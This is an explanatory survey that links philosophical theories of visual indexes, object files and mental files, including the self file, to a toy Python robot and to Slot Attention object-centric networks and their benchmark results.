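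The system would also sometimes exchange two targets without lowering its tracking score, as people do. But the formula is the same whether or not the second cross is a target, so it doesn't explain why people mix up targets with each other more often than with non-targets. The system also has to carry the label "target" from one moment to the next, which is part of what an index was supposed to do. Ayare and Srivastava (2024), in *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing*, call the index theory the prevalent explanation of the task but argue that people can do it without such indexes. There is now fairly strong evidence against a fixed limit of four or five objects, but much less decisive evidence against the idea that something follows each object without relying on its appearance.

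### How instructions reach the indexes

Pylyshyn places indexes in early vision, a part of the visual system that he thinks works independently of what people know and believe. For example, two equal lines with arrowheads at their ends still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Echeverri, in *Indexing the World?*, agrees that tracking has some of this independence. People see objects on a flat screen pass behind edges even though they know that nothing there can really go behind anything else.

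Echeverri objects that Pylyshyn also cuts thought off from the process of indexing, so that thought receives only the finished result. When an experimenter tells a viewer to follow the crosses that flash, the viewer's understanding of the instruction has to affect what her visual system does. If that understanding selects the crosses before any indexes are involved, then vision can select objects without indexes. If it acts only on the finished result, it comes too late, because the indexes are already attached to their objects. Echeverri concludes that the viewer's understanding must influence the indexing itself, which Pylyshyn's account rules out.

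Pylyshyn answers that the influence is indirect. People can move their attention across the scene until it reaches an object that captures an index, just as they can change their heart rate by deciding to run upstairs. Echeverri objects that indirect communication is still communication. If Paul passes on a wedding invitation, the guest learns as much as if the couple had invited her themselves.

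This objection seems too quick, because attention might help a cross capture an index without passing on the instruction, just as a decision to run upstairs changes the heart rate without any information about the decision reaching the heart. But Pylyshyn's answer does imply that attention does some of the selecting. If the experimenter asked people to follow the crosses that had *not* flashed, the flashes would draw indexes to the wrong crosses, and people would have to use attention to find the right ones some other way.

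Pylyshyn stopped calling indexing "preattentive", partly because tracking takes so much effort, although he still thought the mechanism was automatic. Echeverri goes further and proposes that a viewer's goals can guide indexing without changing how it works. This revision would preserve most of what the tracking experiments support.

### Can an index be wrong?

Pylyshyn claims that an index can't misrepresent its object. Misperceiving a thing means taking it for something it isn't, such as seeing a rope as a snake. An index doesn't classify its object as anything, so it can't misclassify it. When the woman at the window took the fox for the neighbour's dog, her index was on the fox, and the mistake was in her file.

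Something seems to have gone wrong when an index jumps from a target to another cross. This is hard to explain on Pylyshyn's view in *The Empirical Case for Bare Demonstratives in Vision*, which is that a visual object remains the same one only because the same index refers to it. By that standard, an index that jumped would still be on the same visual object. The experimenters instead judged answers by the path each cross had actually taken. Pylyshyn can reply that the viewer's judgement "this one flashed" is false, while the index has merely failed to perform its function. That distinction is reasonable, but it assumes that the index's function is to stay with one thing in the world, and the index alone can't determine whether it has done so.

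Pylyshyn's theory must also explain why the index refers to the cross at all. Part of the screen lights up, light crosses the room, an image forms on the retina and nerve cells fire, and each of these events helps cause the index to attach. Kirilov (2012), in *On the Representation of Objects in the Visual System*, calls the problem of deciding which of these causes the index refers to the "which link" problem. The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed asking, roughly, which cause would be shared with a viewer looking from somewhere else. This would exclude the image on the first viewer's retina. But Kirilov argues that it still can't determine whether the index refers to an object, to an event such as its flashing, or to the state of affairs that it is flashing. He suggests that the visual system needs stored descriptions of where and when things were. Using such descriptions regularly would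 bring back much of what Pylyshyn wanted to avoid, including the possibility of error.

Echeverri doubts that causal contact is enough for thought, even when it is clear what the contact is with. Suppose Pierre telephones and says "Hi, it's me." The sound comes from Pierre, but a listener who doesn't recognise his voice isn't yet in a position to think that Pierre is calling. She can still wonder who *that* is, and Pylyshyn introduced indexes to explain this sort of bare reference. To think of the caller as Pierre, she has to connect the voice with what she already knows about him, and an index stores none of that knowledge.

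## From object files to mental files and the self file

The woman who doesn't recognise Pierre's voice on the telephone may still know a great deal about him. Many philosophers would say that she has a mental file on Pierre, a representation that stands for him and stores what she takes to be true of him. She has opened another file for the caller, and if she recognises the voice she can combine the two. Philosophers such as John Perry and François Recanati use mental files to explain how people can think about a particular thing without a description that singles it out. Pylyshyn gave visual indexes much the same role in vision.

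### How a file gets its object

Murez, Smortchkova and Strickland (2020), in *The Mental Files Theory of Singular Thought*, give the example of Patrick, a wombat from Ballarat who was the oldest in the world. Anyone who has heard of Patrick can think that Patrick is cute. This is a singular thought, meaning a thought about a particular individual. Someone who has never heard of him can still have the descriptive thought that the world's oldest wombat, whichever one that is, is cute. If another wombat had been older, the descriptive thought would have been about that wombat instead.

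People can think about things that they describe badly. This is a problem for philosophers who have tried to explain singular thoughts as really descriptive, so that a file would stand for whatever best fits its contents. When the woman at the window took the fox for the neighbour's dog, her record was still about the fox, though it fitted the dog better. A description may also fit more than one thing. If Patrick had an identical twin, a visitor's file on Patrick could fit both animals equally well and still be a file on Patrick.

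Recanati therefore holds that a file refers to the thing the thinker can gain information from by seeing it, remembering it or hearing others talk about it. He calls these connections epistemically rewarding relations. *Some observations on François Recanati's Mental Files* quotes him as writing that a file's referent is "not the entity which best 'fits' information in the file".

Murez and Recanati point out that Pylyshyn and the philosophers also share a more general argument. If every representation referred to things by describing them, each description would depend on other representations, which would depend on further descriptions, and none would connect with the world. This argument proves only that some representations refer directly, so the case for mental files in particular depends on examples like the fox and the twin wombats.

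For some mental files, a description may determine both what the file is about and what belongs in it. A detective could open a file on whoever robbed the bank, add clues as they come in, and remove anything that turns out to be true of somebody else. Because of files like this, Goodman, in *Against the Mental-files Conception of Singular Thought*, denies that having a mental file on something is the same as having singular thoughts about it.

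### One file or two

The logician Gottlob Frege noticed that a rational person can believe contradictory things about one object if she thinks of it in two ways. Suppose the woman on the telephone believes that Pierre is in Lyon. She hears Paris station announcements behind the caller's voice and concludes that the caller is not in Lyon. She now believes of one man both that he is in Lyon and that he isn't, but she has made no mistake in reasoning. Philosophers call a way of thinking of something a mode of presentation, and Frege's constraint says when there must be two of them:

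*If a minimally rational person believes a thing to be F under one mode of presentation, she does not also believe it not to be F under that same mode of presentation.*

Recanati holds that modes of presentation of this kind are mental files. The woman has one file that contains "in Lyon" and another that contains "not in Lyon".

The other constraint concerns inference, and philosophers call it trading on identity:

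*From "a is F" and "b is G", a thinker can rationally infer that something is both F and G only if she thinks of a and b under the same mode of presentation. Otherwise she needs the further premise that a is b.*

In *Mental Filing Systems*, Clarke (2022) gives an example about a dog called Honey. A woman wonders whether all dogs like going out in the rain, and someone tells her that Honey hates it. Her reasoning depends on whether she already knows the dog as Honey or only as "H".

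| With one file | With two files |
|---|---|
| Honey is a dog. | H is a dog. |
| Honey hates the rain. | Honey hates the rain. |
| | H is Honey. |
| So some dog hates the rain. | So some dog hates the rain. |

At some point she has to treat two pieces of information as being about the same thing without a premise that says so. Suppose the left-hand column also needed an identity premise, which she supplied without noticing, saying that the Honey who is a dog is the Honey who hates the rain. To use it, she would have to take each "Honey" in it to be the one in the earlier premises, which would require two more identity premises, and so on without end. File theorists say she can reason without such a premise because she keeps both pieces of information in the same file.

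When she learns that H is Honey, she can merge the two files. The philosopher Peter Strawson thought that the main point of such a statement is to tell the listener what to do with her files, and that it gives her no new fact to put into either of them. People can also split or merge files wrongly even when the information in them is correct. Murez and Recanati report that Sam Wilkinson explains two delusions in this way. A person with the Capgras delusion believes that someone who looks exactly like his wife is not his wife, so he has opened one file too many. A person with the Fregoli delusion believes that strangers are someone he knows, even though they look nothing like that person, and puts them all into one file.

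When files merge, it is hard to say whether each is still the same file. If the file on H and the file on Honey both continue in the merged file, then each is the same file as the merged one, even though they were two different files. *The metaphysics of mental files* deals with this problem, which also arises when one file splits in two.

### The man in the mirror

The philosopher David Kaplan imagined a man who looks into a mirror and sees someone whose trousers are on fire. The man doesn't realise he is looking at himself, so he thinks "His trousers are on fire" and not "My trousers are on fire". In McKay's version (*His Burning Pants*, 1986), the man is alarmed and shouts "Drop and roll!" Then he notices the mirror, panics, and may drop and roll himself.

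Both thoughts are true and about the same man. They must involve different files, because before he notices the mirror the man accepts one thought and would deny the other. But having two files doesn't explain why only one of them makes him roll. Suppose he has lost his memory, and a security guard announces his name over the loudspeakers and says that this person is on fire. He now has the information in a file with his own name on it, but he still looks round for somebody to help. He could also know that the burning man is the tallest person in the shop and do nothing, if he didn't know that he himself was the tallest.

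According to Perry's *Self-notions*, the file that a person uses to think of himself as himself differs from his other files in two ways. It stores what he learns in ways that normally give people information about themselves, and it motivates actions whose success depends on him. Suppose a man sees someone on fire in a mirror and doesn't realise that he is looking at himself. "On fire" goes into his file on the man he sees, and it reaches his self file only when he recognises himself. If he had felt the heat on his legs, "on fire" would have gone straight into his self file, and he would have dropped to the floor without having to work out whose legs they were.

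Recanati also explains what a self file refers to. A file on a fox can refer to the fox because the thinker is watching it, but she may lose sight of it or start watching another animal. A self file relies on identity instead, so it always refers to whoever has it, even if everything in it is false. A man who is convinced that he is Napoleon has false beliefs about himself rather than true beliefs about Napoleon.

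Murez and Recanati also use the mirror example to answer Pylyshyn's claim that pure pointing can't misrepresent its object. Much like an index, the man's thought about "him" depends on seeing someone, not on a description. Yet he mistakes himself for somebody else. So a person can misrepresent something in thought without picking it out by description. An index in early vision may be immune to this sort of error, but only because it plays no part in reasoning.

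### Is a mental file a large object file?

Murez and Recanati regard object files as the precursors of mental files. Both kinds of file refer to a thing through a connection with it, and each remains the same file when the information in it changes. But a viewer has only a handful of object files, which last for moments and belong to perception. A person can have mental files on thousands of people, keep one for fifty years, and use it to plan a birthday party.

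Recanati goes further and proposes, as an empirical hypothesis, that thought uses the same tracking system as perception. Murez, Smortchkova and Strickland tested this by looking for the characteristic effects of object files in other parts of the mind.

Murez, Smortchkova and Strickland find some of these effects elsewhere in perception, and argue that the visual system keeps event files as well as object files. In a 2007 experiment by Justin Wood, people watched short sequences of human actions, such as someone raising an arm, and then had to spot a change in a second sequence. They could remember only about two or three actions. They remembered nine properties spread over three actions better than four properties spread over four actions, so their memory was limited mainly by the number of actions.

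The idea of object files is harder to extend to thought. Object files are for solid things that move as one piece, but people also think about shadows, Santa Claus, the number seven and a watch in pieces on a table. Murez, Smortchkova and Strickland include oneself among the things that object files don't obviously cover, which makes it harder to argue that the self file originates in vision.

Object files may not satisfy Frege's constraint. The constraint is a reasonable test of people's rationality only if they can normally tell whether they are thinking of something in one way or two. In a 2005 experiment by Mitroff, Scholl and Wynn, two objects moved toward each other and then apart, and could have either passed through each other or bounced. When the display made people see the objects pass through each other, the preview benefit still followed the paths of a bounce, so the object files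 did not match what people consciously saw.

The results for thought itself are mixed. If one system kept track of things in both vision and language, remembering words should make it harder to follow moving objects, but people can easily track four objects while remembering four spoken items. In vision, people remember sixteen features of four objects nearly as well as four features of four objects, as if adding features to an existing file took little extra memory. Murez, Smortchkova and Strickland also looked for this effect in memory for facts. In their experiments, which were still under way when they wrote, participants learned up to three facts about each of several people. Performance depended only on the total number of facts, regardless of how they were divided among the people.

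Other memory experiments are more encouraging for file theorists. People find it harder to retrieve facts that put one object in several places ("the palm is in the hotel", "the palm is in the library") than facts that put several objects in one place ("the palm is in the hotel", "the phone is in the hotel"). People seem to store facts that fit into a single situation in a single record. But these records group facts by what they are about, whereas on Recanati's theory a file groups information by where it came from.

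Another argument for a link with vision comes from sign languages. A signer can assign an absent person a location in front of her, then point to that location later to refer to the person. Studies of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which appeared only in the 1970s, suggest that pointing gradually turned into something like pronouns. This makes it more plausible that reference in language grew out of attention to visible things. However, reference could have developed from visual attention and still work quite differently. In some languages, demonstrative words such as "that" have developed into forms of the verb "to be", and nobody would say that "is" expresses a file.

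Murez, Smortchkova and Strickland conclude that the evidence does not support the most ambitious theory of mental files, on which they are a single psychological kind that underlies all singular thoughts and no others. Object files could still be precursors of mental files, because a precursor need not work in the same way as what develops from it. But this means we can't tell whether a mechanism is a mental file just from whether it resembles an object file.

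### Files for things that don't exist

Linguists developed a concept similar to the mental file in the 1970s and 1980s. Lauri Karttunen, Irene Heim and Hans Kamp wanted to explain how listeners follow a text such as "A woman came in. She was carrying a parrot." In their accounts, the listener opens a new record on hearing "a woman", then returns to it on hearing "she" and adds that the woman was carrying a parrot. Karttunen called such records discourse referents. Two discourse referents can contain exactly the same information, as when a story mentions two women and the listener knows only that they came in.

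Unlike a mental file, a discourse referent doesn't have to refer to anything real. In an example from Murez and Recanati, someone describes a dream in which there was a new President, and then adds that "he" telephoned. The listener adds the call to her record of the new President, although there is no such person and the speaker doesn't claim that there is. This record has an identity and contents but no connection with a real object. Recanati thinks people simulate reference in such cases, using an ability they first had for real things.

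### Files, or only filing?

Goodman and Aidan Gray doubt that we need to posit mental files to explain mental filing, in which people treat some of their beliefs as being about the same thing. They think a relation between the beliefs, which they call coordination, is enough to explain why this is rational.

Clarke replies that something must cause people to make these inferences, and that it deserves to be called a file if it has the right structure. That structure consists of an object, such as a cardboard folder, and a changeable collection of categories that belong with it. Because the categories belong with the object, the file's user answers "At least one" when asked how many things fall into all of them. A database can have the same structure, and Clarke leaves open how the brain might realize it. Clarke thinks one can deny that people have such files only by denying that they make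 the inferences or that anything causes them to.

Clarke's argument doesn't establish that each thing has its own separate record, though. Suppose someone has ten beliefs about Honey. Her brain could attach all ten to one record, which takes ten connections, or link every belief directly to every other, which takes 10 × 9 / 2 = 45. Either arrangement would let her combine any two of the beliefs, but they would fail differently. If she lost the direct link between "dog" and "hates the rain", she could still combine each with "brown" but not with each other. If she lost one of the ten connections to the record, she could no longer combine that belief with any of the others. Clarke could call the web of links a file too, but a researcher who can inspect the system's internals would want to know which arrangement it uses.

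According to Clarke, files alone don't make the inferences rational. The thinker also has to watch for signs that a file contains information about two different things, such as conflicting entries, and then remove some of the information or give up the file. Clarke therefore treats the connections that Recanati emphasises as secondary. The philosopher Ruth Millikan describes someone keeping track of a woman called Kate, first by her face at a party, then by her voice from the next room, and later through news from friends. This requires some idea of what Kate is like and where she might be. A file's contents can thus help a thinker find its object, even if they don't determine which object the file is about.

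### Six tests for a file

None of these authors offers a checklist for deciding whether a mechanism in a machine is a file, so the six tests below are this reference's own. Tests 1 to 3 come from the three parts of a file that Murez and Recanati distinguish. Test 4 comes from trading on identity, test 5 from what people do when they learn that two things are one or that one thing is two, and test 6 from Clarke's requirement that a file cause something.

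| Test | Something that fails it |
|---|---|
| 1. The record is distinct from its contents. | A detector for red circles, which has no separate records for two of them |
| 2. Tracking, and not a matching description, ties the record to its object. | The detective's file on whoever robbed the bank |
| 3. The record gathers and revises information. | A photograph |
| 4. Items in one file combine without an identity premise. | Loose notes that say "H is a dog" and "Honey hates the rain" |
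| 5. The system can merge and split files. | A fixed set of records that stays the same after the system learns that H is Honey |
| 6. The file guides behaviour. | Information that a probe can decode but the network never uses |

Test 2 needs some adjustment for a system that only reads text, because such a system can't watch the fox. In the nearest equivalent, the system's record has to stay with the character the text introduced, however the text describes her later. A system that looked for whichever character best matched the latest description would fail.

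A self file must meet two further conditions, both drawn from the burning trousers example. It must take in information that the system gets about itself in a special way, as the man does when he feels the heat, and it must direct the system's own action.

### A self file in twenty-odd lines

A programmer can easily meet most of these conditions on purpose. The following Python program controls an imaginary robot that has a camera, internal sensors and a loudspeaker, and can roll on the floor.

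```python
files = {1: {"red": True}, 2: {"red": True}}
track = {"A": 2}      # the thing the camera is following
self = 1              # the robot's own record

def see(t, fact, value):            # news from the camera
    files[track[t]][fact] = value

def feel(fact, value):              # news from internal sensors
    files[self][fact] = value

def both(p, q):                     # is one thing both p and q?
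    return any(f.get(p) and f.get(q) for f in files.values())

def merge(keep, drop):              # two records, one thing
    global self
    files[keep].update(files.pop(drop))
    for t in track:
        if track[t] == drop: track[t] = keep
    if self == drop: self = keep

def act():
    for n in files:
        if files[n].get("on fire"):
            print("roll" if n == self else "shout")
```

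The robot has a low battery and sees a burning robot in a mirror. The camera is tracking the reflection as "A".

| Command | Record 1 (self) | Record 2 | Is one thing both low on battery and on fire? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `feel("low battery", True)` | red, low battery | red | No | None |
| `see("A", "on fire", True)` | red, low battery | red, on fire | No | Shout |
| `merge(1, 2)` | red, low battery, on fire | (gone) | Yes | Roll |

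The robot behaves just like the man. Its two records are distinct even though they begin with the same contents. They take in new facts, and facts in the same record combine without a further premise. A few more lines of code would let the program split a record. If a heat sensor had called `feel("on fire", True)`, the robot would have rolled at once without needing the mirror.

If the programmer renamed the "self" pointer "x7" throughout, the robot would do exactly the same things. Record 1 is the robot's self file because the internal sensors write to it and the program checks it before making the robot roll. If someone connected a second robot's sensors to `feel`, this robot would roll when the other one caught fire.

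Ball's *Indexicality, Transparency, and Mental Files* describes a similar design for keeping track of time. A computer opens a new numbered file at every clock tick and records the current temperature in the file with the highest number. When a user asks for the temperature now, the computer reads the file that then has the highest number. It seems to have no special file for the present, only ordinary files and a pointer. Recanati could reply that the newest file is a "now" file, which becomes an ordinary one at the next tick. Ball argues that it is very hard to find anything in the computer's behaviour that would decide between the two descriptions. The same is true of the robot, so there is little point in arguing whether it has a special self file or an ordinary file with a special use.

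Much of the difficult work happens outside the program. The robot passes test 2 only if the camera keeps "A" on the same thing, and a person had to type `merge(1, 2)`. The man in the shop worked out for himself that he was looking into a mirror, but the program can't discover that records 1 and 2 belong to one robot, or detect a mistaken merge afterwards. It obeys Frege's constraint because each new value overwrites the old one, so a record can't list something as both on fire and not on fire. But it doesn't recognise the contradiction, and it has nothing like the monitoring that Clarke considers necessary for rational inference.

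The program shows that a computing system can have a self file in the functional sense. It also shows that passing the tests is poor evidence that a system thinks. We do not yet know whether neural networks learn such structures when nobody has programmed them in, or what else a network would need for its use of them to count as thought.

### Whose credit score?

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) apply mental files to neural networks, but to address a different question. They imagine a network called SmartCredit, which takes in about 100,000 numbers about a woman called Lucie, including her income and social media activity, and gives her a credit score of 550. Her bank turns down her mortgage application. Cappelen and Dever ask what makes the output a statement about Lucie, given that her name hardly affects the calculation.

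One answer is that SmartCredit's output really means that something with all the properties in a certain collection, C, is a high risk, and the bank assumes that Lucie is the person who has them. But C is likely to contain mistakes. If C includes somebody else's late payment, Lucie doesn't have all the properties in C, and perhaps nobody does.

Cappelen and Dever suggest treating C as a mental file. They draw on the philosopher Gareth Evans, who held that a name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it. In Evans's example, a young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village, and years later the old villagers mistake a stranger who settles there for him. At first their beliefs about "Turnip" come mostly from the man who left and are wrong about the newcomer. As they get to know the newcomer, he becomes the main source of their beliefs, and eventually the name refers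 to him. Similarly, SmartCredit's output is about Lucie if she is the dominant source of C, even if some of C is false of her. If the bank kept adding another customer's data to C, the output could come to be about that customer.

Cappelen and Dever speak of information that the system receives "in the training stage". This doesn't quite fit their own story, in which the programmers trained SmartCredit on old cases and Lucie sent in her details afterwards. The idea works better for the data she submits. They also accept that what counts as dominant depends partly on the interests of the system's users. If a network that forecasts the American economy begins to rely mainly on data from California, whether its forecasts are then about California or the whole country may depend on what its users want to know.

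This is a proposal about reference, so it bears mainly on test 2. It doesn't require the network to keep anything that works like a file, and Cappelen and Dever warn that the file metaphor can mislead. By the same standard, a program that multiplied each of Lucie's 100,000 numbers by a fixed weight and added up the results would produce a score about Lucie, but it would have no record of her that it could update, merge with another or use for anything else.

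## Slot Attention: networks built with a place for each object

A programmer gave the burning robot its records and decided what went into each one, whereas Slot Attention learns what to put in its records through training. In *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) gave an image network a small set of vectors called slots. They trained it until each slot described roughly one object in the picture, without telling it where the objects were. They compare slots to the object files of Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs because all slots share one format and any slot can hold any object.

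This comparison concerns only the format. The 2020 network processed still images, whereas an object file has to track an object as it moves and changes. Slots came closer to doing that when other researchers extended the method to video.

### How slots divide up a picture

The network first turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, one for each small patch, and adds information about the patch's position to each vector. It draws the slots' starting values at random from a single bell curve. Then it repeats the same round of calculations three times. For patch i and slot j, where D is the length of the keys and queries,

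score(i, j) = key(i) · query(j) / √D

share(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / sum of exp(score(i, l)) over all slots l

weight(i, j) = share(i, j) / sum of share(n, j) over all patches n

update(j) = sum of weight(i, j) × value(i) over all patches i.

The important step is the second line, where Slot Attention divides each patch among the slots, so one slot can gain a larger share of a patch only if the others lose some of theirs. Researchers call this competition between slots. In a language model, each receiving position divides its attention among the positions it draws on. When Locatello and colleagues switched Slot Attention to this more usual kind of division, performance dropped significantly.

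At the end of the round, a small trained network called a gated recurrent unit combines each slot's old vector with its update. It can keep much of the old vector or replace most of it, and it uses the same weights for every slot.

Suppose a picture has three patches, two on a reddish object and one on a blue object. Each patch and each slot is a vector whose first number stands for red and second for blue. The two slots happen to start at (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, this example leaves out the scaling by √D and uses the patch vectors as both keys and values and the slots as queries.

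| Patch | Score, slot 1 | Score, slot 2 | Share, slot 1 | Share, slot 2 | Weight, slot 1 | Weight, slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| (2, 1) | 2.5 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| (0, 3) | 1.5 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.59 |

The shares in each row add up to 1, as do the weights in each column, apart from rounding. Averaging the patches with these weights gives an update of (2.28, 0.72) for slot 1 and (0.95, 2.05) for slot 2. If the updates simply replace the old slots, slot 1's shares of the three patches in the next round are 0.98, 0.79 and 0.02. The slight difference at the start has become a division between the reddish object and the blue one.

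The slots start with random vectors so that they differ. If both had started with the same vector, each would have received half of every patch in every round, and they would never have separated.

After the last round, a decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask, which gives the picture's strength at each point. The network combines the pictures, weighted by their masks, and training reduces the difference between the result and the original. Because each slot is a short vector, it usually helps to use one slot for one compact thing. But nothing in the method refers to objects, and Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that it could equally well group patches by colour or region, depending on the training objective. In one of their five training runs on one dataset of simple shapes, the network divided the pictures into stripes.

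Slot Attention separates objects very well in simple scenes. CLEVR6 contains computer-drawn pictures of up to six solid shapes, such as cubes and spheres. On these pictures, the network's masks scored 98.8 out of 100 on the Adjusted Rand Index, which measures how closely two groupings of pixels match and gives about 0 for a random grouping. The score excludes the background. A network trained on grey versions of the pictures scored 98.5, so the method doesn't depend on colour. A network trained on at most six objects could also separate up to ten when given more slots.

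### From drawn shapes to photographs

Locatello and colleagues expected the method to struggle with complicated backgrounds and textures, because the network has to reproduce every pixel, including fine detail such as blades of grass. A later method called DINOSAUR reduced this problem by having the slots reconstruct feature vectors instead of pixels. The slots receive these vectors from DINO, an image network that other researchers had already trained on unlabelled pictures. The vectors are more informative about what is in each patch than its exact colours are.

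The choice of features affects how the slots divide a scene. DINO has twelve layers, and most methods use only the last. In one photograph in *MUFASA* (Bock, Schüßler and colleagues, 2026), slots using the tenth layer put a person and a dog together. Slots using later layers separated them but also picked up bits of the background. MUFASA runs Slot Attention on several layers, matches the slots that cover the same regions, and combines them. In this photograph, that gave one slot for the dog and one for the person.

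Results on photographs are still far below those on cubes and spheres. A common measure, mean best overlap, takes the best-fitting mask for each real object and divides the area the two share by the total area they cover. It then averages the results, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. An object and a mask of equal size that share half their area score 33.

*QASA* (Ouyang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with SPOT, a strong earlier method that uses a fixed number of slots. The COCO dataset consists of everyday photographs, many of them cluttered, while photographs in the VOC dataset usually show one or a few prominent objects. MOVi-C and MOVi-E consist of computer-generated scenes of scanned household objects, with 3 to 10 objects per scene in MOVi-C and 11 to 23 in MOVi-E.

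| Dataset | SPOT, fixed number of slots | QASA, adaptive number |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 35.0 | 36.7 |
| VOC | 48.3 | 49.7 |
| MOVi-C | 47.3 | 46.9 |
| MOVi-E | 40.1 | 39.1 |

Even the better method thus finds masks for COCO objects that typically fit rather badly.

### Too many slots for one object

The designer of a slot network normally has to choose the number of slots in advance, although the number of objects varies from image to image. If there are too few slots, several objects have to share one, and if there are too many, one object may be split among several. Locatello and colleagues found that surplus slots did little harm on CLEVR6, where they mostly stayed empty. Ouyang and colleagues found that the number of slots mattered a great deal on COCO, where a network with 33 slots and no way of selecting among them scored only 25.5.

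QASA also has 33 slots on COCO, but in training it reconstructs the picture mainly from the slots with the highest quality. A slot's quality is the fraction of its total share that falls on patches where it has a larger share than any other slot. In the worked example, slot 1 has the largest share of the first two patches, so its quality is (0.82 + 0.62) / 1.62 = 0.89. Slot 2 has the largest share of only the third, so its quality is 0.82 / 1.38 = 0.59. The network selects slots in order of quality until they cover 80 per cent of the patches, skipping any that add little new coverage. After training, all 33 slots divide up the picture again, but many of them now end up without a region of their own.

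This raised the COCO score from 25.5 to 36.7, but the designer still sets a maximum number of slots. On the MOVi scenes, a well-chosen fixed number of slots did slightly better, which Ouyang and colleagues attribute to the number of objects varying less in those scenes.

Another solution is to let the network combine slots that cover the same object. Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026), in *When Slots Compete*, measure the overlap between two slots by

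overlap = sum of p × q / sum of (p + q − p × q),

where p and q are the two slots' shares of a patch and the sums run over all patches. Two slots that split every patch evenly have an overlap of 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33. This is the highest possible score, because the shares of a patch can't add up to more than 1. If the most strongly overlapping pair exceeds a threshold, the network merges them, and it repeats this until no pair does.

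The merged slot is an average of the two, weighted by their total shares. If a slot with a total share of 30 patches contains (4, 0) and one with 10 patches contains (0, 4), the result is 0.75 × (4, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 4) = (3, 1). The network also adds the two sets of shares together.

When Chatzisavvas and colleagues added merging to DINOSAUR, its mean best overlap on VOC rose from 44.0 to 47.8. Adding it only after training gave 46.0. Switching off one of the overlapping slots without combining its contents with the other's gave almost no improvement, so the benefit seems to come from pooling the slots' contents as well as from having fewer slots. With merging, SPOT reached 49.5 on MOVi-C and 41.4 on MOVi-E, ahead of QASA on both.

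The rule for merging slots is quite different from people's reasons for merging mental files. The woman who learned that H was Honey combined what she knew from separate occasions. Slot merging works within one still picture and combines slots only if they cover the same patches, so it would never merge two slots that described the same dog in two photographs. It also averages conflicting contents where a person might notice the conflict, and it can't split a slot that covers two objects.

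### Would a segmentation model do better?

A segmentation model outlines each object in an image, usually after training on many outlines that people have drawn or checked. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), Rubinstein and colleagues argued that such models now separate objects better than slots do. To get a separate vector for each object, a researcher can cut the objects out along these outlines and run an image network on each piece. This method works unchanged for any number of objects.

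The COCO scores make this hard to dispute as an engineering point. Supporters of slots can reasonably reply that their networks learn to separate objects without being trained on labeled outlines, which matters to anyone asking whether a system can discover objects for itself. However, slot networks applied to photographs depend heavily on what DINO has already learned.

Better outlines, however, would not bring a segmentation model closer to a system of object files, because they would not connect an object in one picture with anything in the next. An outline shows only where an object is in one picture, and a vector computed from the cut-out piece describes only what it looks like there. A slot network for still images doesn't connect objects across pictures either.

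### Carrying slots from frame to frame

Video versions of Slot Attention choose starting slots at random only for the first frame. For each later frame, the network starts from the slots it computed for the frame before, often after a trained step that adjusts them for what may have changed.

In the worked example, slot 1 ended the first round at (2.28, 0.72). If it starts the next frame with that vector, it will get most of whatever is red there, and its contents will shift towards the object's new appearance. After many frames, the original contents may be entirely gone, even though each version of slot 1 came from the one before. A slot carried over in this way is much more like the woman's record of the fox.

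The example also shows how a slot can lose its object. Suppose the red and blue objects swap colours between two frames without moving. Since these vectors contain only colour, slot 1 would go to the wrong object. Real slots also contain information about position, which could keep them on the right objects. People rely mainly on position and movement in such cases, but how much a slot network relies on them depends on its training.

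*Dual-State Slot Attention* describes the main kinds of training researchers have tried to keep each slot on the same object. SAVi, an early video model, was trained to predict how each part of the picture was moving. VideoSAUR, from 2023, was trained to predict how similar each patch would be to the patches of a later frame. SlotContrast, from 2025, was trained to make each slot resemble itself in the next frame more than it resembles any other slot.

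Even so, slots often swap objects, especially when the objects move fast or pass behind one another. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) traces this to two features of the standard design.

One is the third line of the algorithm, which divides a slot's shares by their total. Suppose an object has gone behind a wall, and its slot has a share of only 0.02 in each of three visible patches, while another slot has 0.98. After the division, both slots give each patch a weight of one third, so the hidden object's slot fills with a description of the visible object. Tran and colleagues multiply each weight by the square root of the share. The weights of the hidden object's slot then fall to about 0.05, while the other slot's stay at 0.33.

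The other is that the same vector must change whenever its object looks different, so that the model can reconstruct each frame, but should change as little as possible, so that the slot stays recognisable from frame to frame.

### A separate vector for identity

Tran and colleagues therefore give each slot two vectors, a local state for what the object looks like now and an identity state for what stays the same. At frame t,

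query(t) = identity(t − 1) + T(local(t − 1), frame t)

local(t) = weighted sum of the values in frame t

identity(t) = G(local(t), query(t)),

where T is a trained step that looks for the object's last appearance in the new frame and G is a gated recurrent unit. Training the identity state does not alter the local state. When Tran and colleagues removed this barrier, the Adjusted Rand Index for whole clips of MOVi-C fell from 68.6 to 56.9. For whole clips, the index also penalises slots that swap objects.

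The method did best on YouTube-VIS, a collection of real videos. Excluding the background, it scored 70.1 on the index, compared with 63.0 for the next best method. Tran and colleagues also reported IDF1, a score out of 100 for how consistently a system gives each object the same label throughout a video. Their method scored 28.7, nearly double the 14.8 of an earlier method, RandSF.Q, but a score this low means that slots still often fail to stay with the same object.

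They tested hidden objects directly on 53 clips from MOVi-C in which something disappeared completely and came back.

| Method | Adjusted Rand Index | The same, without the background |
|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | 47.4 | 64.4 |
| RandSF.Q | 69.1 | 65.0 |
| Dual-State Slot Attention | 71.3 | 70.1 |

The lead over RandSF.Q in the first column is too small to prove much, because the same index varied between training runs on the full MOVi-C test with a standard deviation of about 9 points. Tran and colleagues list objects that stay out of sight for long periods as an unsolved problem.

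The identity state is itself a description, even though separating identity from appearance resembles what the first file test requires, a record distinct from its contents. On YouTube-VIS, a small network could tell what kind of object a slot was on from the identity state almost as well as from the local state (90.7 versus 91.4 per cent correct). The local state was clearly better only for the object's exact location. Across frames, the local state varied about a third more than the identity state, so the two differ in degree.

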